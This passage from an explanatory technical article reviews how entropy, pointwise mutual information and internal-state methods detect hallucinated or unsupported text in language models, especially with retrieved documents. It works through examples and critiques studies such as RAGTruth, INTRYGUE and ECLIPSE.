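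According to The Decoder's *When language models hallucinate, they leave "spilled energy" in their own math*, spilled energy reached an average AUROC of 0.775 over nine benchmarks on Mistral-Instruct, compared with 0.634 for logit-based confidence and 0.656 for classifiers trained on the model's internal states. The classifiers dropped to near chance on datasets outside their training data, which is a reason for caution about the higher values that Liang and colleagues obtained with trained classifiers. Instruction tuning made the confidence scores less useful but raised the AUROC of spilled energy from 0.739 to 0.775 for Mistral and from 0.687 to 0.732 for Llama-3.

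These results depend on measuring the right tokens. In an answer about the capital of Italy, the method should score only "Rome" or "Sydney", not the rest of the sentence. This restriction improved detection by up to 24%, but picking out the answer is much harder in a long summary than in a reply to a trivia question. Outside the answer, spilled energy gives false alarms on punctuation and at the beginnings of sentences. Both energy methods need the logits, so they don't work with APIs that return only log probabilities, because the softmax removes the logits' overall level.

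## What retrieved documents do to entropy

Most of the language-model results so far concern answers from memory. Adding a document to the prompt may not make entropy track support more closely, even though the document either settles the answer or leaves it open. According to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), retrieval lowers uncertainty when it supplies evidence the model lacks, but raises it when that evidence is irrelevant, incomplete or contradictory. A single entropy score combines these effects.

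Entropy is a weak signal of whether text is supported by its context. When human annotators marked the unsupported text in real answers, average token entropy had an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.65. Some studies report far better results and others far worse, largely because they tested different kinds of error.

### Five conditions

*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) sets out five conditions for how a model's uncertainty should change when a document is added to the question. The conditions assume that the document is correct and doesn't contradict itself. The table applies them to one of the paper's examples, the question "What is the name of Manchester United's stadium?" The correct answer is Old Trafford.

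| Answer without the document | Answer with the document | What the document contains | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Trafford | Old Trafford | The right answer | Fall |
| Wembley | Wembley | The right answer | Rise |
| Wembley | Old Trafford | The right answer | Fall |
| Old Trafford | Wembley | The right answer | Rise |
| Old Trafford | Old Trafford | Nothing relevant | Stay about the same |

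The two conditions in which the answer changes follow from the principle that a wrong answer should have higher uncertainty than a right one. Soudani and colleagues justify the other three by intuition. For instance, a model that persists with "Wembley" after reading a document that names Old Trafford should at least become less sure. The conditions omit some cases, such as a model that switches from one wrong stadium to another. Because the document is correct by assumption, testing a measure against these conditions can't show whether it tracks the document's support for an answer or the answer's truth.

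### What happened to the scores

The experiment used two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama2-chat and Mistral, and about 3,000 questions from each of three sets: Google searches (NQ-open), trivia (TriviaQA) and questions about people and things that are often obscure (PopQA). The irrelevant documents were random passages. Soudani and colleagues estimated predictive entropy by sampling ten answers to each question and averaging their negative log probabilities. This measure differs from average token entropy.

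| Model and questions | No document | Irrelevant document | Right document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-chat, PopQA | 1.29 | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| Llama2-chat, NQ-open | 1.98 | 1.92 | 1.19 |
| Llama2-chat, TriviaQA | 1.14 | 1.42 | 0.96 |
| Mistral, PopQA | 1.51 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Mistral, NQ-open | 1.98 | 1.28 | 1.32 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.96 | 1.08 | 0.74 |

Soudani and colleagues found that any document, even an irrelevant one, lowered uncertainty on three measures that depend on how similar the ten answers are to one another. Their general conclusion that any document lowers uncertainty is too strong for predictive entropy, which rose on TriviaQA when the document was irrelevant. Predictive entropy did worst with Mistral on NQ-open, where a random passage lowered it slightly more than the right one did.

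Part of the fall may come from the wording of the prompt. The prompt included an instruction to answer in at most ten tokens only when a document was supplied, and short answers leave less room for variation. The last two columns are a fairer comparison because they share a prompt. The right document gave the lower entropy in five of the six rows there, so the measure responds to relevance.

On the PopQA questions where Llama2-chat kept its answer after reading a random, irrelevant document, predictive entropy rose only from 0.90 to 0.91. The overall fall on PopQA must therefore have come from the questions where the document changed the answer, which is arguably more worrying.

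Most measures fell, as they should, when the model ended up with the right answer. On PopQA, with passages found by keyword search, Llama2-chat's predictive entropy fell from 0.74 to 0.42 when it kept a right answer and from 1.38 to 0.35 when it switched to one. But predictive entropy also fell in two cases where it should have risen: when the model kept a wrong answer (from 1.07 to 0.75) and when it switched from a right answer to a wrong one (from 0.93 to 0.64). Neither of these two falls was statistically significant, but the corresponding falls in semantic entropy were. On TriviaQA, predictive entropy rose from 0.95 to 1.33 when the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

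These tests don't always involve a real contradiction. In the main version, Soudani and colleagues compared each answer with a reference answer and counted wrong answers as contradicted by the document. But a keyword search can return a passage that doesn't mention the stadium, and nothing in that passage should make a model that still answers "Wembley" less certain. A second version, which used a model to check for contradictions directly, gave similar results.

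Larger and newer models don't consistently become less uncertain when given a relevant document for a question they already answer correctly, though this is the easiest condition to meet. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) tested three models from the Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen3 families, measuring confidence by the mean log probability of the generated tokens. Confidence rose significantly in all six tests on TriviaQA and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require multi-step reasoning, but in only one of six on Natural Questions and PopQA.

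### Repairing the score with a fact-checker

Soudani and colleagues then corrected the scores with a second model that reads the document. Let $r_1$ be the answer without the document $c$, and $r_2$ the answer with it. The corrected uncertainty is

$$U_{\text{corrected}} = (k_4 - \alpha)\,U, \qquad \alpha = k_1\,E(r_1,r_2) + k_2\,R(c,q,r_1) + k_3\,R(c,q,r_2)$$

Here $E$ measures whether the two answers mean the same, and $R$ measures how well the document supports an answer to the question $q$. Both range from 0 to 1. The best version took $R$ from MiniCheck, a model trained to check statements against a source, and set the four constants to 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 and 1.20. If the model keeps its answer and the document fully supports it, $\alpha$ is 1 and the uncertainty falls to a fifth of its original value. If the model keeps its answer but the document does not support it at all, $\alpha$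 is 0.05 and the uncertainty grows by 15%. A score of 0.60 would become 0.12 in the first case and 0.69 in the second.

The correction helped on all three question sets. These are the AUROC values for detecting Llama2-chat's wrong answers:

| Questions | Predictive entropy | Corrected | Semantic entropy | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-open | 0.649 | 0.699 | 0.675 | 0.759 |
| TriviaQA | 0.682 | 0.719 | 0.734 | 0.798 |
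| PopQA | 0.616 | 0.643 | 0.638 | 0.725 |

Soudani and colleagues see this as evidence for their conditions, since scores that satisfied more of them also detected more errors. But the two did not always improve together. On NQ-open, the correction improved the AUROC even though predictive entropy rose less often when the model kept a wrong answer, in 37% of cases instead of 48%. The correction puts a weight of 0.90 on MiniCheck's verdict about the final answer, so most of the improvement probably comes from the fact-checker. Measuring what entropy still contributes would require comparing the corrected score with MiniCheck alone.

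### False documents

Entropy depends on the probabilities, not on which word gets which one. In the interest-rate example, a news report that moved the probability of 0.9 from "raise" to "cut" would leave the entropy at 0.39 nats. In *URAG*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason for not using entropy in their benchmark of retrieval systems. They turned the tasks into multiple-choice questions and measured how many options a system had to keep to include the right one with a chosen probability. Better accuracy often came with lower uncertainty, but not when the retrieved documents were irrelevant or noisy.

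A false document can make a model more certain than it was without context. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B who the president of the United States is. Without context, the most likely first token was "Joe", for Joe Biden, which was right when the model was trained. When the prompt included the false statement that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the most likely token became "Ol". The paper lists the logits of five tokens in each case. Converting them into probabilities over those five tokens gives an entropy of about 0.09 nats without context, almost exactly zero with the false statement, and 0.49 nats with a neutral prompt that contained only a request to think about who had won.

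Zhou and colleagues' main experiment used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages, and 1,000 from Natural Questions. A GPT model rewrote the supporting passages to make them plausible but wrong. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times without a passage, 15 times with the correct one and 15 times with the false one. The researchers looked at the questions that a model mostly got right without a passage and mostly got wrong with the false one. On these questions, uncertainty stayed low for all three models and its distribution narrowed. Gemma3-12B was the most confident in its wrong answers.

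The measure was not entropy but an estimate of epistemic uncertainty from the $K$ largest logits $z_k$ at each step:

$$\text{EU}_t = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(z_k + 1)}$$

Large logits count as strong evidence, so they lower the uncertainty estimate. Unlike entropy, this estimate changes if every logit rises by the same amount. Zhou and colleagues also averaged only the lowest uncertainty values in each answer, so the result describes the most confident tokens. They chose questions on which the false passage had reversed the model's answers, which are the ones where it had the strongest influence. The experiment shows that confident errors of this kind exist, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary search system causes them.

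When a model follows a false passage, its text is still supported by the context. In the brochure example, "The tower opened in 1899" follows from the misprint, so a detector of unsupported text should give it a low score, even though a detector of false text should give it a high one. The model's prediction may show no sign of the misprint. Entropy can be low, much as it was when translation models copied foreign words, so the document itself has to be checked.

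### RAGTruth

Testing whether entropy signals support requires real answers with reliable labels. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu et al., 2024) contains 17,790 responses from six models to three kinds of task: answering everyday questions from three retrieved passages, describing a restaurant or bar from structured data and reviews, and summarising news. Two annotators independently marked the exact words in each response that were unfaithful to the source. They agreed on 91.8% of responses as a whole and 78.8% of marked spans, and a third review covered cases where they differed considerably.

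RAGTruth's labels separate *conflicts* with the source from *baseless information*, which the source doesn't contain, and divide each into evident and subtle cases. Baseless information was much more common, especially in answers to questions. It counts as hallucination even if it may be true, because the labels record whether the source supports a statement. For example, a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards is marked if the data don't mention cards, although a separate tag records that it could be correct.

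In one conflict, a passage stated that the best time for a 3D ultrasound is between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The model attached a phrase from the passage to the wrong claim when it advised scheduling the scan between 20 and 32 weeks for the best pictures.

Hallucinations appeared in 29% of the answers to questions, about 30% of the summaries and 69% of the descriptions of businesses. The last figure depends partly on Niu and colleagues' decision to count it as a hallucination when a model took an empty data field to mean "no". The models are also old now. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that the rate in the question-answering part ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B.

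### How copying raises and lowers entropy

Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, looked inside language models to find out why entropy works poorly with retrieved documents. Their explanation starts with *attention heads*, the components that let a model use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Each head gives every earlier token a weight and passes on information mainly from those with the highest weights. An *induction head* continues earlier patterns. If the brochure contains "Gustave Eiffel" and the model has just written "Gustave", the head gives a high weight to "Eiffel" in the brochure and makes the model more likely to write it next. To find these heads, researchers give a model a random sequence of tokens twice and see which heads, during the second copy, give a high weight to the token that came next in the first.

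Copying concentrates probability on one token, which lowers entropy, as the hypothesis predicts. But induction heads also seem to activate *entropy neurons*, units in the model's last layer that raise entropy. These neurons add a large amount to the hidden state while hardly changing which tokens are most likely. The model then rescales the hidden state to a standard size before computing the logits, so a larger contribution from these neurons shrinks the rest of the state and the differences between the logits. The effect is similar to raising the temperature. For example, if logits of 4, 0 and 0 become 2, 0 and 0, the same token stays on top but the entropy rises from 0.18 to 0.67 nats. An answer copied from the document can therefore have a higher entropy than copying alone would produce.

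Kuleshova and colleagues tested both parts of this account on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage. They took correct answers during which the induction heads were very active and replaced the output of the five strongest heads with its average value. Entropy rose more than when they did the same to five random heads, and the activity of the entropy neurons fell, as expected if the heads drive them. Separately, switching off 30 entropy neurons in the same way lowered entropy, while switching off 50 random neurons had almost no effect. Disabling the heads raised entropy, so their net effect is to lower it, and the entropy neurons only partly cancel this.

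The proposed correction, INTRYGUE, reduces the entropy score when induction heads are active. It relies on a side effect. When a head finds nothing to copy, its attention tends to collect on an unimportant token, such as a line break. For each head, the *SinkRate* $s$ is the largest average share of attention that any one token receives while the model writes the answer. A high SinkRate means that the head is idle. The score for an answer is then

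$$\text{INTRYGUE} = f(s_1,\dots,s_k)\cdot g(H_1,\dots,H_T)$$

where $s_1,\dots,s_k$ belong to the $k$ strongest induction heads and $H_1,\dots,H_T$ are the token entropies. One version takes the lowest SinkRate and the highest entropy, and the other takes the mean of each. Suppose two answers both have a highest token entropy of 2.0 nats. If the lowest SinkRate is 0.3 in one and 0.9 in the other, their scores are 0.6 and 1.8, so the answer that involved more copying looks safer.

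The table gives AUROC values for some of the tests. Humans labelled the RAGTruth answers, and GPT-4o labelled those from CoQA and XSum, a set of news articles to be summarised in one sentence.

| Test and model | Mean entropy | Highest entropy | INTRYGUE, lowest and highest | INTRYGUE, means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth questions, Mistral-7B | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| RAGTruth questions, Llama-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
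| RAGTruth questions, Llama-2-13B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| RAGTruth summaries, Mistral-7B | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| RAGTruth summaries, Llama-2-7B | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| RAGTruth summaries, Llama-2-13B | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| XSum, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| XSum, Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| CoQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
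| CoQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The first column is average token entropy. Its six RAGTruth values are probably the most direct evidence on whether entropy tracks support, because the errors occurred naturally in the models' own answers and people checked the text against the source. The signal there is weak. It is much stronger on CoQA, where half the answers are no longer than about five words, so there are few routine tokens to dilute the entropy of an uncertain word in the average.

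The gate adds about 0.1 on RAGTruth questions and much less elsewhere. Many of the smaller gains are within the variation between random data splits, typically 0.03 to 0.08. Kuleshova and colleagues also used labelled answers to choose the number of heads, though they found a fixed number worked about as well. For Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth questions, a classifier trained on attention weights did better, with 0.76.

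Correct answers aren't always copied from the context. About a tenth of the CoQA answers are a bare yes or no, and the gate can wrongly flag more of the correct ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, average entropy flagged 31% of the correct yes-or-no answers, and INTRYGUE flagged 43%. A model can also copy from the context and still give an unsupported answer. The model that gave the wrong weeks for an ultrasound may well have had active induction heads, since it reproduced a phrase from the passage. Kuleshova and colleagues also warn that a faithful copy of a false document will get a low score. INTRYGUE needs the attention weights, so it doesn't work on closed models.

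### One passage or two

An uncertainty score can mean something entirely different depending on how much the retrieved passages cover. In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, Ansari and Agrahari (2026) tested this with four models of about 4 to 14 billion parameters on HotpotQA and on SQuAD, a set of reading comprehension questions. They used perplexity, which ranks answers in the same order as mean surprisal.

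The first experiment used planted errors. A model wrote a faithful answer from the retrieved passages and a version with one unsupported change, such as a different date. With the two groups matched by length, perplexity distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91 across all eight combinations of model and question set. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53.

Planted errors are an easy test for surprisal, but they reveal little about entropy. Suppose the brochure gives the correct year and the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to 1889 and 0.01 to 1899. If someone plants 1899 in the answer, the surprisal at that position rises from 0.01 to 4.6 nats, while the token entropy is 0.06 nats either way. A planted error is also one that the model would seldom have made on its own.

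Next, Ansari and Agrahari let the models make their own errors and varied the number of retrieved passages. With a single passage, perplexity performed worse than chance in two of the five combinations they tested. Each row below covers 100 answers per model.

| Passages | Gemma-3-4B on HotpotQA, unsupported | AUROC | Qwen2.5-14B on SQuAD, unsupported | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 0.285 | 93 | 0.200 |
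| 2 | 30 | 0.754 | 43 | 0.757 |
| 3 | 32 | 0.790 | 43 | 0.759 |
| 4 | 26 | 0.825 | 48 | 0.827 |

With one passage, supported answers tended to have higher perplexity than unsupported ones. Ansari and Agrahari read the answers and found two reasons. Sometimes the passage lacked the decisive fact and the model supplied one from memory with high confidence. In other cases, the model declined to answer but repeated names from the question that the passage didn't support. Stock refusals like these have low perplexity because they are easy to predict. The judge counted them as unsupported, though many people would call them the right response. To the extent that refusals caused the reversal, it reflects the labels more than a failure of the score.

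The figure of 0.200 also comes from 93 unsupported answers and only seven supported ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.40. The whole interval is below chance, though, so the reversal is probably real. The recovery with a second passage did not happen in every case. Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA stayed between 0.62 and 0.66 with two to four passages.

On 875 RAGTruth answers, the average AUROC of perplexity was 0.584. The four models were scoring answers that other models had written, so perplexity measured how unlikely each answer was under the model scoring it. Kuleshova and colleagues had each model score its own answers to RAGTruth questions, and perplexity reached 0.64 for Mistral but only 0.48 and 0.46 for the two Llama models. Average entropy did better than perplexity for all three models, while Malinin and Gales found the opposite in translation. Results for perplexity therefore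 don't show whether entropy would do better or worse.

### A correlation of 0.85

Olufadewa and colleagues report the most favourable result, a correlation of 0.85 between entropy and hallucination rate over 2,000 answers about financial filings (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 0.87). They used entropy for routing. If an answer based on ten retrieved chunks had entropy above 1.2, their system discarded it and had a second model read the full documents. On LongBench v2, a test with very long documents, the system scored 56.9%, compared with 58.4% for always reading the full documents and 41.2% for using only the retrieved chunks. Across their benchmarks, it read the full documents for 18.2% of the questions.

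The correlation of 0.85 looks too high to describe individual answers. The hallucination rate was 6% at the lowest entropies and 72% at the highest. If each answer is either grounded or not, and the rates are roughly constant within each range, no mixture of answers from these two ranges would give a correlation above about 0.7. Answers in between would normally lower it. The reported figure may instead describe hallucination rates averaged over groups of answers with similar entropy. Averaging removes the variation between answers, so the correlation can be high even if entropy is a mediocre guide to any one of them. This is hard to settle because the paper doesn't explain who or what judged the 2,000 answers.

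Routing sent 18.2% of the questions back to be answered from the full documents. This could raise accuracy by at most 18.2 points, and on LongBench v2 accuracy rose by 15.7. To produce that gain alone, entropy would have had to select almost only questions that the model got wrong from the chunks and right from the full documents. The same study's figures for high-entropy answers suggest that entropy is much less accurate than that, so other parts of the system may have contributed.

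The misleading passages in the test set also made errors easier to detect with entropy. Olufadewa and colleagues inspected 100 high-entropy failures and traced 67 to retrieval errors in which the top-ranked chunk was on the right subject but factually contradictory. Zhou and colleagues also gave their models false passages, yet uncertainty stayed low, probably because their rewritten passages were consistent, while a set of ten chunks can contain both the false statement and the correct one. A model given 1889 in one chunk and 1899 in another has reason to split its probability between the two years, but it has no such reason if it is given only the misprint.

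Missing evidence has a less predictable effect. If the model hasn't learned the answer, it may spread its probability over many guesses, as in the birthday example, which makes high entropy a useful warning. But a model that has learned an answer, correct or not, can give it confidently without the evidence, as some did when Ansari and Agrahari gave them a single passage. The same detector could therefore work well for questions about obscure company filings and badly for questions about famous landmarks, even with the same search system.

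## Comparing predictions with and without the context

Low entropy means that a model gives one token nearly all the probability, but it doesn't show whether this is due to the document or to training. One way to find out is to compute the probability of each token in the finished answer twice, once given the question and the document and once given only the question. If the probability of a date falls sharply without the document, the model probably took the date from the document. Scoring a finished answer is much faster than generating one, so this takes far less computation than sampling ten new answers.

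### Three measures of the document's effect

If $x$ now stands for the question alone and $d$ for the document, each position in the answer has two distributions:

$$p_t(v) = P(v \mid x, d, y_{<t}), \qquad q_t(v) = P(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Researchers compare them in three main ways:

$$\Delta H_t = H[q_t] - H[p_t], \qquad \text{PMI}_t = \ln\frac{p_t(y_t)}{q_t(y_t)}, \qquad \text{KL}_t = \sum_{v \in V} p_t(v)\ln\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

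The *entropy difference* measures how much the document narrows the prediction. *Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) measures how much the document raises the log probability of the token in the answer, and is negative if the document lowers that probability. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far the document shifts the whole distribution. It is never negative, and is zero only if the distributions with and without the document are the same.

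Suppose a model reads a news report, gives "raise" a probability of 0.6, "hold" 0.3 and "cut" 0.1, and writes "raise". The table shows two predictions it might have made without the report.

| | Report changes the prediction | Report changes almost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Without the report (raise, hold, cut) | 0.05, 0.35, 0.60 | 0.58, 0.31, 0.11 |
| Entropy with the report | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Entropy difference | −0.07 | 0.02 |
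| PMI of "raise" | 2.48 | 0.03 |
| KL divergence | 1.27 | 0.001 |

The entropy given the report is the same in both columns, but PMI and KL divergence differ greatly. The entropy difference does badly here. It is slightly negative in the left column because the model was a little more certain without the report, but of a different word.

KL divergence is the expected PMI of the next token before it is drawn, just as entropy is the expected surprisal. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) subtracts one from the other at each token to detect text written by AI. If the model in the left column writes "cut" instead of "raise", the KL divergence is still 1.27, but the PMI is −1.79. A detector of unsupported text has to judge the words the model wrote, so PMI is the more direct measure. The PMIs of all the tokens also sum to the log probability of the answer with the document minus its log probability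 without it.

Entropy can fall without the model getting closer to the right answer. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) proves this for reasoning steps. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) points out that rewarding a search agent for lower entropy can reward it for becoming confidently wrong. It instead rewards a rise in the log probability of the correct answer, which works in training but not in a detector, because the detector doesn't have the correct answer. The entropy difference does depend on how relevant the context is, though. In *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents* (2026), lessons retrieved for a problem lowered entropy much more than randomly chosen lessons did.

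*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson et al., 2024) uses the KL divergence as a "persuasion score" for a context. If the prediction without a context is the average of the predictions with one, the average KL divergence and the average entropy difference over many contexts both equal the mutual information between context and answer. For a single context, the two measures can differ, as in the table. In tests on six small models, contexts that mentioned the person or place in the question had higher persuasion scores than contexts that didn't, for at least 95% of open question types.

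But the KL divergence doesn't show which answer the context moved the model towards. For one of the models, the contexts that got it to repeat their answer had significantly higher scores than the others for only 59% of the types of open question and 34% of the yes-or-no types. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures movement towards a chosen answer. The simplest measure is the change in that answer's probability, which is 0.55 for "raise" in the left column and 0.02 in the right. Unlike PMI, it gives little weight to changes between tiny probabilities. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a PMI of 4.6, the same as a rise from 0.01 to 1.

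All these measures depend on what replaces the document. Deleting it also shortens the prompt, and Soudani and colleagues found that even a random passage can lower a model's uncertainty. *Does More Retrieved Evidence Help Visual Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Diffusion Language Models?* (2026) compares each retrieved image with a blank one of the same shape, so that the entropy difference reflects the image's content rather than the presence of another image. For text, an irrelevant passage of the same length would be a rough equivalent.

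### Switching to PMI when entropy is high

In *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2022), van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister used entropy and PMI together to keep unsupported text out of summaries. They first measured the entropy of two summarisation models as each predicted, word by word, the journalists' summaries of the 500 BBC articles that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. The models were a Transformer trained from scratch and BART, which had extensive pretraining.

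| Tokens in the journalists' summaries | BART | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 2.390 | 3.689 |
| First token of an unsupported span | 3.115 | 4.197 |
| Later tokens of an unsupported span | 2.449 | 3.741 |

(The columns follow the paper's main text. Its appendix swaps the two models, and also two of the Transformer's figures, apparently by mistake.)

Entropy was clearly higher at the start of an unsupported span but then fell almost to the level of supported text in both models, so averaging over the whole span would hide most of the signal. This fits the finding by Yeh and colleagues that the start of a false statement makes the rest easier to predict. However, journalists wrote the spans, so the figures measure how hard it was to predict a person's unsupported addition, not how uncertain a model is when it makes its own.

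Van der Poel and colleagues suspected that an uncertain model falls back on words that are common in its training data whatever the article is about. Their decoder penalises such words, but only when the entropy reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{score}(v) = \ln P(v \mid d, y_{<t}) - \lambda\,\mathbf{1}\{H_t \ge \tau\}\,\ln P(v \mid y_{<t})$$

Below the threshold, the score is ordinary log probability. Above it, with $\lambda = 1$, the score is PMI. Suppose a common word has a probability of 0.4 with the article and 0.3 without it, while a more specific word has 0.3 and 0.05. Ordinary decoding ranks the common word higher, but PMI ranks the specific word higher, at 1.79 against 0.29. The best $\lambda$ for the Transformer was 0.13, a much smaller adjustment that would leave the common word slightly ahead in this example. The probabilities without the article also came from a separate language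 model, so the score partly reflects differences between the two models.

The results were mixed. FACTScore and FactCC each use a trained classifier to check whether the article supports a summary, and ROUGE-L measures its overlap with the journalist's summary.

| Model and decoder | FACTScore | FactCC | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary beam search | 0.155 | 0.221 | 0.252 |
| Transformer, switch to PMI | 0.167 | 0.193 | 0.249 |
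| BART, ordinary beam search | 0.126 | 0.232 | 0.372 |
| BART, switch to PMI | 0.128 | 0.227 | 0.372 |

FACTScore improved, but FactCC got worse. Van der Poel and colleagues trusted FACTScore more because its classifier was trained on this kind of summary, but they had no human ratings to show which metric was right. In one of their examples, the article described a driver who killed a police community support officer, but the Transformer with the new decoder wrote that the crash "killed a couple". The word "couple" does appear in the article, where the driver admits he had drunk "a couple of pints of Peroni". If that is where the word came from, the decoder made the summary depend more on the article without making it better supported.

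Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, changed how the prediction without the article is made. They argued that a word can be common in one subject and rare in others, so the fair comparison is with a model given the subject but not the details. Their decoder extracts three keywords from the article, such as "economy", "businesses" and "GDP", and puts them in both prompts. One article contained a prediction that many Scottish businesses would have a successful 2017. The earlier decoder produced the claim that the Scottish Chambers of Commerce had "issued a warning", a phrase typical of economic news, whereas the new one produced the claim that the organization expected a successful year.

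The average gain was small. On 11,333 articles with BART, AlignScore, another automatic measure of support, was 60.0 for ordinary beam search, 60.1 for the earlier decoder and 60.8 for the new one. When Chae and colleagues removed the entropy threshold and penalised common words everywhere, the new decoder scored 60.6, so the threshold added only 0.2 points. They also reviewed 500 summaries and found errors in 232, including 57 with wrong numbers, names or statistics. Even a large gain in AlignScore would not necessarily mean better summaries, because a random sentence copied from the article scored 97.6 and is usually a poor summary.

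### ECLIPSE

*Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance* (Singha, 2025) applies the comparison to finished answers. Its method, ECLIPSE, estimates semantic entropy from ten sampled answers and computes the log probability of the answer under test with and without the evidence. It then calculates the difference between the two log probabilities (the answer's total PMI), their ratio, and a measure called *capacity*, which is the difference multiplied by 1 if none of the facts in the answer contradict the evidence, 0.5 if some do, and 0 if all do. A logistic regression combines these measures with the highest token probability. The paper also proves that a certain trade-off between entropy and capacity has a single best value, but the detector doesn't use this result.

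The test data consisted of 100 questions with passages from company filings and earnings calls. Each question had one correct answer and one that Singha had made false, by changing a number by 10–50%, swapping a name, reversing a claim such as "revenue increased", or adding an invented fact. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the AUROC rose as the regression received more measures:

| Measures | AUROC |
|---|---|
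| Semantic entropy | 0.50 |
| Adding capacity | 0.68 |
| Adding both log probabilities | 0.81 |
| Adding their difference and ratio, and the highest token probability | 0.89 |

The 92% cut in hallucinations in the paper's title comes from keeping only the 30% of answers that the detector rates most reliable. Two of those 60 answers were hallucinated, compared with 26 when semantic entropy was used to select the answers.

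The comparison does not test semantic entropy fairly. As the paper defines it, semantic entropy is computed from answers sampled for the question and the evidence, so it should be the same for the correct and false versions of an answer, apart from sampling noise. An AUROC of 0.50 would therefore be expected even if semantic entropy were excellent at detecting the model's own errors. The full method has an advantage because it uses the answer itself. Its capacity measure also checks directly for contradictions, the kind of error Singha planted, and Singha acknowledges that this may inflate the result.

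Planted errors are also easy to detect from log probabilities, as they were in the first experiment by Ansari and Agrahari. The log probability with the evidence might be enough to detect them, without comparing it to the log probability without the evidence, but Singha doesn't report how well it works alone.

In the regression, a higher maximum token probability predicted more hallucination, contrary to Singha's expectation. Singha attributes this to overconfidence, in which a model assigns high probability to memorised text that doesn't fit the context. That may be right, but the sign of this coefficient doesn't show that confident answers were more often false. The regression estimates the effect of each measure with the others held fixed, and several measures are computed from the same two log probabilities.

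To test how much ECLIPSE relies on real log probabilities, Singha repeated the experiment with Claude 3 Haiku, which doesn't return them, and substituted rough estimates based on properties of the answer. The AUROC fell to 0.59. Singha notes that the change of model may explain part of the drop. A drop is still plausible without that change, since every measure except semantic entropy is calculated from token probabilities. This matters in practice because the strongest closed models of 2026 don't return log probabilities either.

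### Looking inside the model

*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) measures a document's influence in a model's hidden states, because output probabilities reflect that influence only after the model has combined it with everything else. An open-weight model reads the answer with and without the documents, and CORTEX subtracts one hidden state from the other at each token. A small neural network, trained on answers with labelled hallucinations, then scores each token from the difference. The answer can come from a closed model, because CORTEX only needs the hidden states of the model that reads it.

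CORTEX also addresses a weakness of PMI, which can miss a document's influence when it passes through earlier answer text. Suppose an answer takes the year 1899 from the brochure and repeats it two sentences later. At the second mention, the reader can copy the year from the answer itself, so removing the brochure hardly changes the prediction. CORTEX therefore computes how much the documents changed the earlier answer tokens that the current token attends to, and gives the network this information too.

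On RAGTruth questions, CORTEX had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 for individual tokens, depending on the reader. The best detector that read the answer only once had 0.89 to 0.91, and surprisal had 0.47. But CORTEX's advantage over the best single-reading detector may not come from the comparison itself. With Qwen3-8B as the reader, the difference between hidden states alone had an AUROC of 0.907, about the same as that detector. The gain came from adding the influence of earlier tokens and from a final step that makes neighbouring tokens' scores more alike. For whole answers, Furumai and colleagues found no consistent advantage.

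*TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) traces the documents' influence in one reading. It calculates the probability the written token would have if the network stopped after each of its parts. If an attention block raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.25, the block contributes 0.15. TPA divides this contribution among the question, the documents, the earlier answer and the current token in proportion to the attention each receives. If the block has a single head that gives 60% of its attention to the documents, their share is 0.09. The other three sources are the initial representation of the token, the layers thought to store much of the model's knowledge, and the final rescaling step. The seven contributions add up to the token's actual probability.

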